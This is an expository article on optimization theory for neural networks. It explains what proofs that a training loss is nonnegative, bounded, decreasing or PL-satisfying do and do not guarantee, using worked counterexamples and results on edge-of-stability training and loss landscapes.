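# What Proved Properties of a Training Loss Do and Do Not Guarantee

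## Losses, training and the steps from a proved property to safety

Neural networks and other machine learning systems get their behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until some measure of error, called the loss, becomes small. The loss is a mathematical formula, so people can prove things about it, such as that it never falls below zero, that it stays under some bound, that its slope has no sudden jumps, or that a training step lowers it. Research papers often contain such proofs, and readers sometimes take them as evidence that training will succeed or that the trained system will be safe. How far they are right depends on premises usually left out of the proofs.

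### Loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function that turns an input x into an output. Its parameters, written θ, are the adjustable numbers inside it. In supervised learning the designer supplies N examples, each of which pairs an input x_j with the correct output y_j, and training looks for parameters that bring the network's outputs close to the correct ones. Where the output is a quantity such as a price or a temperature, the task is called regression, and the usual loss is the average squared error:

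L(θ) = (1/2N) · Σ (y_j − f_θ(x_j))²

Here f_θ(x_j) is the network's output for the input x_j, and the factor of one half is there only to simplify the derivative. Other texts call this number the "training objective", "cost" or "empirical risk".

The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a short enough step the opposite way lowers the loss, unless the gradient is zero. Gradient descent repeats that step:

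θ_(k+1) = θ_k − h · ∇L(θ_k)

The number h is the step size, or learning rate. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) explains that a constant step that is too large can make the procedure diverge, and one that is too small makes it slow. If the steps shrink too fast over time, progress dies out while the parameters are still far from any point where the gradient is zero. Most large networks train with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a few randomly chosen examples.

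All of this concerns the training loss, which is the loss on the N examples. The designer wants a small expected loss, which is the average loss over every input the system might meet, including new ones. Computing that average requires complete knowledge of where the data come from, so practitioners minimize an estimate of it instead, as *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains.

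Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, divide the resulting gap into approximation, statistical and optimization error. Approximation error is how much worse the best network of the chosen design is than the best predictor of any kind. Statistical error comes from having a finite sample, and they measure it as the largest difference between training loss and expected loss across all networks of that design. Optimization error is how far the final training loss is above the lowest achievable one. On average, the expected loss of the trained network exceeds the best possible value by no more than the approximation error, plus twice the statistical error, plus the optimization error. Many theoretical analyses bound the approximation and statistical errors but assume that the optimization error is zero, meaning that training finds the exact minimum. A reader should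 therefore check whether a bound on a network's accuracy applies to the network that training produces or to an ideal one that training may never reach.

### What a convergence theorem looks like

A convergence theorem consists of assumptions about the loss, a description of the algorithm, and a conclusion about where the algorithm ends up. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) contains a standard example.

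The assumptions are that the loss has a minimum, that it is convex and that it is smooth. Convex means that a straight line between any two points on the graph of the loss never passes below the graph, which rules out separate valleys. Smooth means that the gradient changes by at most some constant β times the distance the parameters move. The algorithm is gradient descent with a constant step size h no larger than 1/β. The conclusion is that after t steps

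L(θ_t) − L_min ≤ ‖θ_0 − θ*‖² / (2ht)

where L_min is the lowest value of the loss, θ_0 is the starting point and θ* is any parameter setting that attains the minimum. Twice as many steps halve the bound.

Convexity holds for squared error when the model is linear in its parameters, but it generally fails for neural networks. Without convexity, the guarantee is much weaker. Weissmann proves that for a smooth loss and a constant step below 2/β, any point that gradient descent keeps returning arbitrarily close to must be stationary, meaning that the gradient there is zero. The theorem does not guarantee that such a point exists or, if one does, that it is a good setting. "Gradient descent converges" can describe either this result or the stronger one for convex losses, so the meaning of the claim depends on the assumptions.

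### Three senses of "local"

Writers often call a property of a loss "local" to warn against reading too much into it. The word has at least three meanings here, and they need different warnings.

"Local" can mean "near one point in parameter space". A local minimum is a setting of the parameters that no nearby setting improves on, though a distant one may. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, point out that local minima that are not global exist even for a single neuron and a single example. Their loss is (y − vφ(wx))², where v and w are the parameters and φ is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take x = y = 1 and w = −1. The neuron outputs zero for every w close to −1, so small changes to the parameters leave the loss at 1. Setting v = w = 1 brings the loss to zero. A global property, by contrast,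 holds across the whole parameter space. Garrigos and Gower stress that the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, a condition under which every stationary point is a global minimum, is global in this sense and therefore strong. Logistic losses, common in classification, typically satisfy it on every bounded region but not on the whole space.

"Local" can also describe a property that one can check from the loss formula alone. For example, a sum of squares is nonnegative whatever the step size, starting point or algorithm. Whether the loss falls at every training step depends on all three.

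In engineering, the word often means "true of a component but not of the whole system". A network may give the right output for every input that engineers examine, while the machine it steers still reaches a dangerous state. Researchers have studied this problem closely in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

The squared-error loss is nonnegative everywhere on its domain. This property does not describe how any component behaves, and it is local only in the sense that it follows from the formula, without any argument about training. Nonnegativity holds at good and bad parameter settings alike, so it cannot distinguish between them. The usual complaint that a property "only holds locally" misses this problem.

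### The questions between a proof and safety

Suppose that someone has proved a property of a loss and wants to conclude that the resulting system is safe. Six questions lie in between:

1. Does the loss settle to a limit as training continues?
2. Do the parameters themselves settle to a point?
3. Is that limit a global minimum, with no better setting anywhere?
4. Does a small loss mean that the network has found the right solution?
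5. Does a component with the right solution make the whole system safe?
6. Does the program that actually runs match the mathematics of the proof?

One theorem can answer several of these questions. Weissmann shows that if a smooth loss is also strongly convex, which means that it curves upward at least as steeply as some fixed parabola, then small constant steps take the parameters to the one global minimum. More often, a theorem answers only some of them. Sun and colleagues split the optimization error into the distance still to go when training stops and the distance between the eventual limit and the global minimum. Classical convergence proofs address the first distance but often not the second. Proofs can also be wrong, as was the original convergence proof for Adam, a widely used relative of gradient descent.

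A theorem about only the loss and the optimizer cannot resolve the questions about the right solution, the whole system and the running program. Those questions concern new data, physical surroundings and computer arithmetic, none of which appears in L(θ).

### One nonnegative loss, six open questions

A small regression problem shows how little a nonnegative loss guarantees. In *Convergence Analysis of Neural Networks*, Holzmüller (2019) trains a network on the six points (−3, −1), (−2, 2), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (2, −2) and (3, 1). The loss is the average squared error defined above, so it is nonnegative for every model.

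The simplest model is a straight line through the origin with slope θ. Expanding the squares gives the loss L(θ) = 1 + (7/3)θ², with gradient (14/3)θ. Suppose gradient descent starts at θ = 1, where the loss is 10/3. With step size 3/14, the largest that the theorem for convex losses allows here, it reaches the best slope, θ = 0, in one step. With step size 6/7, every step multiplies θ by −3. The first three slopes are then 1, −3 and 9, with losses of about 3.3, 22 and 190, and the loss continues to grow without limit. The loss is nonnegative in both runs, so nonnegativity alone does not guarantee that the loss converges.

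With a step size of 3/7, each step turns θ into −θ, so the slope alternates between 1 and −1 forever. The loss is 10/3 at both values, so it converges even though the parameter does not, and it converges to a value well above the minimum.

A smaller step easily fixes that failure. Another failure, which is harder to fix, occurs when a neural network replaces the line. Holzmüller uses a network with one hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons, whose output is a curve made of straight pieces joined at kinks. Under a common method of setting the starting parameters, all the kinks begin at x = 0. Training quickly pulls the curve toward the best straight line on each side of zero, which for these data is y = 0. As the curve gets closer to those lines, the gradient shrinks and the kinks slow down, stopping before they reach the nearest data points at −1 and 1. The loss approaches 1 because the curve does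 not bend where it needs to in order to fit the data.

In a thesis, Holzmüller proves that a network with five hidden neurons can reach zero loss on a uniform distribution over six points, but that gradient descent with suitably small steps ends with a loss of at least 1, with a probability that approaches certainty as the hidden layer grows. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, extend the result to a large class of one-dimensional data distributions and report numerical evidence of the same behaviour in some higher-dimensional ones. Holzmüller also argues in the thesis, from simulations and rough calculations, that scaling the random starting parameters differently makes the failure unlikely. If so, success depends on where training starts, while the formula for the loss and the proof that it is nonnegative stay the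 same.

Now suppose that training does reach zero loss. This guarantees that the curve passes through the six points, but it puts no condition on any other input. One zero-loss curve connects the points with straight lines and gives 0 at x = 0. Another, with a few more kinks, rises to 5 there and comes back down to the next point. If the true value at x = 0 is 0, the second curve is badly wrong there, but the training loss doesn't include that point. Choosing between the curves requires more data or an assumption about the true relationship.

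A machine can be unsafe even if its network has learned the right curve. Suppose a network trained with the same kind of loss sets the power of a tank's heater from a thermometer reading, and matches the engineer's intended setting at every reading. If the thermometer lags, the heater keeps running after the tank has become too hot. Each output changes the tank's temperature, which determines later readings, but the loss has no term for the tank or the delay.

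The last gap is between real numbers and the numbers a computer stores. In the earlier line example with step size 6/7, the loss grows about ninefold at each step. In exact arithmetic it stays finite and nonnegative. In the common 32-bit format, which holds numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, the sum of squares overflows after about forty steps and the program reports infinity. About forty steps later the parameter overflows too, the update subtracts infinity from infinity, and the loss becomes "not a number", for which the test "greater than or equal to zero" returns false.

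## Nonnegative, bounded and decreasing losses

Nonnegativity is often the easiest property of a loss to prove, but on its own it implies nothing about training. If a loss never falls below some number m, which may be negative, then subtracting m gives a nonnegative loss, L(θ) − m. The two losses have the same gradients, so gradient descent with the same start and step sizes visits the same parameters on both. Proving that a loss is nonnegative therefore guarantees no more about gradient descent than proving that it has some lower bound.

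A nonnegative loss cannot fall below zero, so gradient descent cannot decrease it without limit, as it can with L(θ) = −θ. The loss may never reach zero, however. For example, 1 + θ² is nonnegative, but its lowest value is 1. Designers sometimes build a loss so that reaching exactly zero proves something about a system, but nonnegativity alone does not prove it.

### Why a decreasing loss has a limit

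If a loss is bounded below and no training step increases it, the loss converges. Let L_0 ≥ L_1 ≥ L_2 ≥ ... be its successive values, and let ℓ be their greatest lower bound. For any ε > 0, some value L_K is less than ℓ + ε, since otherwise ℓ + ε would be a greater lower bound. Every later value is at most L_K and at least ℓ, so it is within ε of ℓ. The loss therefore converges to ℓ.

The argument doesn't use any facts about gradients, networks or data, so ℓ can lie anywhere between the lower bound and the starting loss. A program that never changes the parameters also satisfies the argument's assumptions.

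A real descent can stall too, on the friendliest of losses. Take L(x) = x², which is nonnegative, convex and smooth and has its only stationary point at the global minimum, x = 0. The gradient is 2x. Let the step sizes be 1/(2(t+1)²) for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each step then gives

x_(t+1) = x_t · (1 − 1/(t+1)²)

From x = 1 the parameter moves to 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and 3/5. After T steps it is (T+2)/(2(T+1)), which tends to one half. So the loss falls at every step but converges to a quarter of its starting value, at a point where the slope is still half as steep as at the start. The parameter doesn't reach zero because the step sizes add up to only about 0.32, and no further property of x² could change that.

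### The descent lemma

To rule out such stalling, a proof has to show how much the loss falls at each step. The standard tool is the descent lemma, which applies to smooth losses and uses their smoothness constant β. (Much of the literature writes L for this constant and calls such losses "L-smooth".)

Move the parameters from θ to θ + d in a straight line. The change in the loss is the slope along the line, added up over the whole move:

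L(θ + d) − L(θ) = ∇L(θ)·d + ∫₀¹ (∇L(θ + sd) − ∇L(θ))·d ds

The first term is the change that the starting gradient predicts. The integral is the correction for the gradient changing on the way. At the fraction s of the move the parameters have travelled s‖d‖, so the gradient has changed by at most βs‖d‖, and the whole integral is at most (β/2)‖d‖². Gradient descent sets d = −h∇L(θ), which gives

L(θ_(k+1)) ≤ L(θ_k) − h(1 − βh/2) · ‖∇L(θ_k)‖²

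The bracket is positive exactly when h is below 2/β, and then every step lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero. In Holzmüller's six-point straight-line regression, β is 14/3, so the threshold is 3/7. This is the step size at which the slope alternated forever between 1 and −1.

Now add up the inequality over T steps. The total fall cannot exceed the starting loss minus the floor. For a nonnegative loss and h = 1/β, this leaves

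smallest ‖∇L(θ_k)‖² among the first T points ≤ 2β · L(θ_0) / T

Nonnegativity is useful here because it replaces an unknown lower bound on the loss with a known one, zero. The derivation doesn't use convexity. It also explains the failure on x² with shrinking steps. The sum of h‖∇L‖² stays finite, but if the step sizes h also have a finite sum, the gradients need not shrink.

The guarantee is only near-stationarity, meaning that the gradient is small somewhere along the path. Taking a hundred times as many steps makes the bound on the gradient's length ten times smaller. The point where the gradient is small could be a minimum, a saddle or a flat stretch high above the minimum. Holzmüller's network of 16 neurons, whose gradient shrank while its loss approached 1, is consistent with this guarantee. Proving that a small gradient implies a small loss requires a further assumption, such as the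 Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality.

### Bounded losses and plateaus

Some papers also prove an upper bound on the loss. This is useful in statistics because a bounded loss limits how far the average over a sample can stray from the average over all inputs. For optimization, an upper bound is more of a drawback. Once a convex curve starts to rise, it keeps rising at least as steeply, so a convex loss that is bounded above on the whole parameter space must be constant. A non-constant loss with such a bound is therefore not convex, and theorems for convex losses do not apply to it.

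A ceiling forces the loss to flatten out as well. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, it can rise by at most 1 along a straight stretch of length R, so the average slope there is at most 1/R. Consider

L(w) = w²/(1 + w²)

This loss lies in [0, 1) and is smooth, with β = 2. Its only stationary point is the global minimum at w = 0. At w = 100 the loss is 0.9999 and the gradient is about 0.000002.

The time that descent takes is easy to compute for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The parameter then follows dw/dt = −2w/(1 + w²)², and the time needed to get from 100 down to 1 is

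∫ from 1 to 100 of (1 + w²)²/(2w) dw = ½ [ln w + w² + w⁴/4] from 1 to 100 ≈ 12.5 million

Going from w = 1 to w = 0.01 takes less than 3 more units of time. With the step size 1/β = 1/2, gradient descent needs about two steps for each unit of time, or some 25 million steps to reach w = 1. The time grows with the fourth power of the starting distance, so a start at w = 1,000 takes ten thousand times as long. The loss does eventually go to zero, as a theorem would guarantee, but after a million steps w is still about 99 and the loss is still about 0.9999. The loss curve up to that point is a flat line near the worst possible value, and a near-stationarity test with a tolerance of 0.00001 would pass before the first step.

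The same thing happens with classifiers. Suppose a network computes a score z and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the correct answer is 1, the squared error is at most 1. At z = −10, where the network is confidently wrong, its slope is only about −0.00009. The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)) has no upper bound, but it is easier to train on here because its slope at the same point is almost exactly −1, so training corrects the mistake quickly.

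### Losses that settle while the parameters do not

The logistic loss can converge to its lowest possible value while the model's parameters grow without bound. Take a single example with correct answer "positive" and a model whose score is its one parameter, w. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)), which is nonnegative, convex and smooth. It approaches zero as w grows but never reaches it. Starting from w = 0, gradient flow obeys e^w + w = t + 1, so w grows roughly like ln t while the loss shrinks like 1/t. After a million time units w is near 14, and after a trillion it is near 28. Garrigos and Gower's bound for convex losses does not cover this case, because it contains the distance to a minimizer and this loss has none.

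The same happens on any separable dataset, meaning one where a linear classifier can get every training example right. Scaling up that classifier's weights makes every answer more confident and lowers the loss further, so no finite weights minimize it.

Scaling up the parameters leaves the classifications unchanged, so only the direction of the parameters matters for classification. That direction often settles, but it may do so slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies about the smallest possible case, with two ReLU neurons and two training points, −1 with a negative label and 1 with a positive one. It uses the exponential loss e^(−z), which has the same tail as the logistic loss. The paper analyzes the robustness margin, the smallest shift of a training point that changes the network's answer. The best possible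 margin is 1, which the network reaches when the boundary between the two answers is at 0.

Gradient descent brings the boundary to 0 in the limit, but very slowly. The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator approaches a constant set by the starting parameters, while its denominator grows only like ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that for almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5, the gap to the best margin shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t and no faster. In 10,000 simulated runs with a common random initialization, 2,368 reached a small training loss. The theoretical distribution implies that about a tenth of such runs end with a numerator of 1 or more. With a numerator of 1, the denominator must reach about 100 to bring the margin within 0.01 of the best, which takes something like e^100 steps, a number with 44 digits.

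Robustness can get worse while the loss improves. Under that initialization the biases start at zero, so in the runs that succeed, the boundary starts at its best position. Any imbalance between the two starting weights then moves the boundary away from there, although every update raises the score of the correct answer on both points and so lowers the loss. The authors think larger networks are highly unlikely to avoid the slow rate, but their proof covers only this network.

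In all these cases the parameters run off to infinity, and it is tempting to think that a path which stays in a bounded region must settle down. That is false even for very smooth losses. Haskell Curry sketched the reason in 1944: a surface can have a spiral gully that winds round a circle infinitely often, and a path of steepest descent will follow it. Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, wrote down an explicit surface of this kind, a "Mexican hat". In polar coordinates, with radius r and angle α, it is

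f(r, α) = e^(−1/(1−r²)) · [1 − (4r⁴ / (4r⁴ + (1−r²)⁴)) · sin(α − 1/(1−r²))] for r < 1

and f = 0 for r ≥ 1. The function is positive inside the unit circle and zero on the circle and beyond it. At the circle all its derivatives exist and equal zero, so the two pieces join without any kink.

If gradient flow starts at a point inside the circle where α = 1/(1−r²), computing the two components of the gradient shows that the path keeps satisfying this equation. As r approaches 1, the angle α grows without limit, so the path circles forever and comes arbitrarily close to every point of the unit circle. On the path the sine is zero, so the loss is e^(−α), and each lap divides it by e^(2π), or about 535. The loss converges to its global minimum and the gradient tends to zero, but the parameters stay bounded without converging.

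On a computer, a run would appear to have stopped. Near the circle the angle grows like ln t, so each lap takes about 535 times as long as the one before. The example matters for proofs because it shows that the parameters need not converge even when the loss decreases, the gradient vanishes and the parameters stay bounded, however smooth the loss is.

### How the Łojasiewicz inequality stops the circling

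The inference is valid if the function is also analytic. A function is analytic if near every point it equals its Taylor series, the infinite polynomial built from its derivatives at that point. The Mexican hat is not analytic on the unit circle. All its derivatives are zero there, so its Taylor series is zero, but the function is positive just inside the circle.

The mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved that an analytic function cannot be too flat in relation to its height. Around any point θ* there is a neighbourhood, a constant c > 0 and an exponent μ, at least 0 and strictly below 1, such that

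‖∇L(θ)‖ ≥ c · |L(θ) − L(θ*)|^μ

This limits how far gradient flow can still travel. Let θ* be a point that the path keeps returning close to, and shift the loss so that L(θ*) = 0. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the gradient's length times the speed of the path. By the chain rule and the inequality, L^(1−μ) then falls at least c(1−μ) times as fast as the path gets longer. But L^(1−μ) cannot go below zero, so

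remaining length of the path ≤ L^(1−μ) / (c(1−μ))

as long as the path stays in the neighbourhood. When the path comes very close to θ* with the loss already tiny, its remaining length is too short for it to leave, and it must converge to θ*. For x² the inequality holds with c = 2 and μ = 1/2, and the formula gives a remaining length of |x|, which is exactly right.

The Mexican hat narrowly fails the condition. The ratio of ‖∇f‖ to f tends to 1 along the spiral, which follows from the gradient that Absil and colleagues compute. This corresponds to μ = 1, the smallest exponent the inequality excludes, at which the bound on the length becomes infinite.

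Absil and colleagues extend the argument from gradient flow to algorithms that take discrete steps. They require each step to lower the loss by at least a fixed fraction of the product of the gradient's length and the step's length, and they rule out steps that move the parameters without changing the loss. For an analytic loss, the parameters then either converge to a single point or go to infinity. Gradient descent with a constant step size below 2/β meets both requirements, by the descent lemma.

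The logistic loss is analytic, but on separable data its iterates diverge to infinity, which the conclusion allows. When the iterates do converge to a single point, that point need not be stationary, as the paper points out. The descent on x² with shrinking steps satisfies both of the paper's conditions but converges to a point other than the minimum. A rule against overly short steps, such as a constant step size, prevents this.

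Analyticity also affects whether gradient flow paths that start near a local minimum stay near it. *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems* (Absil and Kurdyka, 2006) shows that for analytic functions, a point is stable under gradient flow exactly when it is a local minimum. For functions that are merely smooth, being a local minimum is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability.

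Networks built from tanh or sigmoid units have analytic squared-error losses, but the kinks in ReLU units make the loss non-analytic. However, the proof only requires the inequality to hold near the limit point, and Absil and colleagues note that many non-analytic functions satisfy it.

### Training at the edge of stability

All of this depends on the descent lemma, which requires a step size h below 2/β. For a network, β is the greatest curvature of the loss along the path. Researchers measure this curvature by the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. The lemma would describe real training if the sharpness stayed below 2/h.

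Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that it does not. They trained networks with plain gradient descent, using the whole training set at every step so that random sampling could not affect the results. In one run, they trained a small tanh network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, with a step size of 0.01. The sharpness climbed until it reached 2/0.01 = 200. The parameters then began to oscillate more and more widely along the direction of greatest curvature, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. Yet training did not break down. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over long stretches, although it rose at many individual steps. They saw the same pattern in eleven networks of different designs, with two kinds of loss, and in a small language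 model.

An engineer could keep the guarantee by choosing a small enough step size, but training could take much longer. Cohen and colleagues calculated the slowdown for VGG, a well-known image network. When VGG is trained with infinitely small steps, its sharpness rises from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a step size that satisfies the lemma throughout must stay below 0.0009, and training takes at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it took 329. They also tried resetting the step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which makes the loss fall at every step, but this did clearly worse than a fixed step size that often raised the loss.

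So a missing guarantee is not evidence that training will fail, and "the loss decreases at every step" is often untrue of training that works. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why such training doesn't diverge, based on a cubic approximation of the loss instead of the usual quadratic one. When the parameters swing a distance x along the direction of greatest curvature, the gradient there contains an extra term, ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness. Each step therefore also pushes the sharpness down, more strongly when the swings are wider. Once the sharpness is back below 2/h, the swings shrink.

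The loss does fall steadily along a smoothed path that averages out the swings, but this is not a theorem. The path is derived by informal reasoning, and the evidence for it is that it closely predicts real training runs, so far only for training on the full dataset. Rigorous results exist for simpler cases, such as the function constructed in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) to reproduce the behaviour.

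Large models are trained on random batches, mostly with relatives of Adam, and their threshold is no longer simply 2/h. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes an inequality that researchers have repeatedly revised to fit new measurements, and adds a correction that depends on the optimizer. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), Cai, Huang and colleagues ran the largest test on language models, examining over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, corrected for negative curvature, and simulated training on the approximation to see which step sizes would make it diverge.

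At many checkpoints the explosion began very near the step size actually in use, so these runs sat at the edge too. This pattern disappeared after large cuts in the step size and when the batches were small. At the largest peak step size Cai and colleagues report, about ten times the estimated threshold, the final loss was worse. They also found negative curvature in every setting, meaning that the loss bends downward in some directions. After the first phase of training, this curvature was less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. It still shows that these runs pass through regions where the loss is not convex, so a theorem for convex losses does not describe them. Whether the results carry over to much larger models is open.

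### A descent guarantee for general feedforward networks

An older difficulty with applying the lemma to networks is that in general no single β bounds the curvature of the loss. The output of a multilayer network contains products of weights from different layers, so the curvature can grow without limit as the weights grow. Many proofs avoid this problem by assuming extremely wide networks, whose parameters barely move during training.

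*Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) does not need that assumption. Its theorem covers feedforward networks of any width and depth, with any dataset and any starting parameters. The activation functions must be smooth and grow at most linearly, which allows tanh, sigmoid and smoothed versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself. The loss must be nonnegative and smooth as a function of the network's output. This smoothness condition is much weaker than smoothness in the parameters, and squared error meets both requirements on the loss.

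In place of a constant β they prove a bound that grows with the weights. For a network with D layers, the change in the gradient is at most the distance moved times a polynomial of degree 2D − 2 in the sizes of the weights at both ends of the move, with a further factor for the current loss. From this they derive their own descent lemma and a rule for the step size, which must shrink as the weights grow. With that rule the loss falls at every step. Because it cannot fall below zero, the gradients multiplied by the step sizes have to shrink, as in the classical argument. What remains is to show that the weights cannot grow so fast that the step sizes vanish too early, as they did on x². The result is

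smallest ‖∇L‖² among the first T points = O(1/T^(1/D))

The theorem again guarantees only near-stationarity. It does not guarantee that the final parameters are the best ones visited, that the parameters converge, or that the loss comes near its minimum. The stationary point may even lie "at infinity", as with the logistic loss. This appears to happen in one of the paper's experiments, where a two-layer network with shared weights was trained for 1,000 epochs. Its loss levelled off above that of the deeper networks while its weights kept growing.

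The bound also shrinks slowly. For a network with D layers, making it ten times smaller takes 10^D times as many steps, which is 10,000 times as many for four layers and ten billion for ten. If the weights stay bounded, a constant step size restores the classical rate of 1/T.

The step sizes the proof prescribes are also far too small to use. For a four-layer tanh network with a linear output, the logistic loss and images of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, the constants in the formula alone make the step size smaller than one six-billionth, and the weights reduce it further. In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan replaced these constants with a hand-tuned number and trained on random batches. This schedule converged faster and more steadily than comparable constant step sizes, which supports the form of their rule, but the theorem does not cover those runs.

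## Stationary points, local minima and global minima

The descent lemma shows that gradient descent with suitable steps gets close to a stationary point, or at least to a point where the gradient is small. The value of that guarantee depends on the kind of stationary point. A local minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than at any nearby point, so every point on a flat floor counts as one. Local minima that are not global are called "suboptimal" or "bad". A saddle is a stationary point with both lower and higher points arbitrarily close to it. The function x² − y² has one at the origin, where it rises along x and falls along y.

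"Basin" is a looser term. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2020) defines it as a closed and bounded set of parameter settings with strictly higher loss everywhere just outside it. A flat region is therefore a basin if the loss rises on every side of it, but not if one side lacks that rise, even though points in the region can still be local minima.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

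The strongest common way to exclude bad stationary points is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. It requires a constant α > 0 such that, for every θ,

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ α · (L(θ) − L_min)

Where the gradient is zero, the left side is zero, so the loss must equal L_min. Every stationary point is then a global minimum.

The inequality also gives a rate. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so the gap L − L_min falls at least at the rate α times itself. It therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). For gradient descent with a step size h of at most 1/β, the descent lemma gives a fall of at least (h/2)‖∇L‖² per step, and the PL inequality turns this into

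L(θ_(k+1)) − L_min ≤ (1 − αh/2) · (L(θ_k) − L_min)

The gap shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step. Optimization papers call this "linear" convergence, and other fields call it exponential. If αh/2 is 0.01, the gap is a million times smaller after about 1,375 steps.

A loss can satisfy the inequality without being convex. For example, x² + 3 sin²x curves downward in places but satisfies the inequality with α of about 0.35. A loss that satisfies the inequality can also have many global minima, as in (x + y)², which is zero along a whole line. However, it cannot have saddle points or local maxima above its minimum value, and neural network losses usually have some. Many papers therefore aim for a weaker property, that the loss has no suboptimal local minima.

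### One good minimum and a run to infinity

The weaker property does not guarantee that descent succeeds, even in one dimension. Take

f(x) = (x² + x⁴/4) / (1 + x²)²

The function f(x) = x²(x² + 4)/(4(1 + x²)²) is nonnegative and smooth, with slope x(2 − x²)/(1 + x²)³. The slope is zero only at x = 0, where f is zero, and at x = ±√2, where f reaches its highest value, 1/3. The only local minimum is therefore the global one.

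If gradient descent starts at x = 2, where f is 0.32 and the slope is −0.032, the first step moves right, away from the minimum, and the slope is negative everywhere further out. With a constant step size, x cannot converge, because its limit would have to be a stationary point and there are none beyond √2. Instead, x grows without bound while f falls toward 1/4. Under gradient flow, x grows roughly like (4t)^(1/4), so after a million time units it is near 45 and the loss is about 0.25025. The loss is bounded on both sides and never rises during the run, the gradient tends to zero, and there are no bad local minima, yet the loss stays above three quarters of its starting value. If the starting point is drawn from a standard normal distribution, about 16 percent of runs end this way.

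Liang, Sun and Srikant (2019) pointed out in *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* that most work on the loss landscapes of neural networks did not rule out decreasing paths to infinity. They proposed a stronger goal, to prove "no bad local minima and no decreasing paths to infinity". Their example is the loss (xyz − 1)² for a three-layer linear network with one weight per layer. Every local minimum of this loss is global, with a value of 0. But at the points (−1/k, √k, 1/k), the loss is (1 + k^(−3/2))², which falls toward 1 as k grows.

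A landscape can contain a decreasing path that training does not take. In this example, gradient flow changes x², y² and z² at the same rate, so the differences between them stay constant. Gradient flow cannot follow the sequence of Liang and colleagues, because y² − x² grows without limit along it. It cannot reach infinity by any other route either, because all three weights would have to grow together and the loss would grow with them. Liang and colleagues note that it is unclear whether practical algorithms diverge on such landscapes. Descent does diverge on some losses, such as the function f.

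Adding a regularizer, a term that penalizes large weights, can rule out paths along which the loss keeps decreasing while the weights go to infinity. If the original loss is nonnegative and the penalty goes to infinity whenever the weights do, then their sum also goes to infinity, so it cannot keep decreasing along such a path.

A penalty can also create new bad minima. With 0.0001x² added to f, the run that starts at x = 2 ends near x = 8.3, at a local minimum with a loss of about 0.26. Adding 0.01x² instead leaves x = 0 as the only stationary point, and descent succeeds from every start. The penalty therefore has to suit the loss, and Liang and colleagues prove that a suitable one exists for classifiers with one hidden layer, more neurons than training examples and a squared version of ReLU. They penalize the cubes of the weights, with small coefficients that avoid a set of measure zero.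 Every local minimum of the penalized loss then classifies all the training examples correctly. They prove a similar result for some deep convolutional networks. In both theorems, such a minimum need not be a global minimum of the loss.

### A theorem that depended on its definition of "local minimum"

An early result about neural networks shows how much can depend on such definitions. According to *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2021), Poston and colleagues proved in 1991 that the squared error of a network has no suboptimal "local minimum" if the network has one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and more hidden neurons than training examples. They also proved that arbitrarily close to every point there is another point where a path of strictly decreasing error starts, so no barrier of positive height separates any point from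 a good one.

In 1999 Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers objected that the proof used an unusually strict definition of a local minimum. Under the usual definition, the result does not exclude suboptimal local minima. They gave an example of such minima in an extended version of the XOR problem, a small classification task.

Petzka and Sminchisescu illustrate the difference with the function x²(1 − y²). The function is zero on the segment where x = 0 and y lies between −1 and 1, and it is nonnegative near every point of the segment, so each of these points is a local minimum in the usual sense. But a path can follow the segment to y = 1 and continue to negative values, such as −3 at (1, 2), without the function ever increasing. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers called such a set a non-attracting region of local minima.

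Gradient descent can still get stuck there. If gradient flow starts at x = 0.1 and y = 0.5, x goes to zero while y barely changes, and the flow stops at about (0, 0.503). Another path from the same start leads past y = 1 to much lower values, with the loss strictly decreasing all the way, but it isn't the path of steepest descent.

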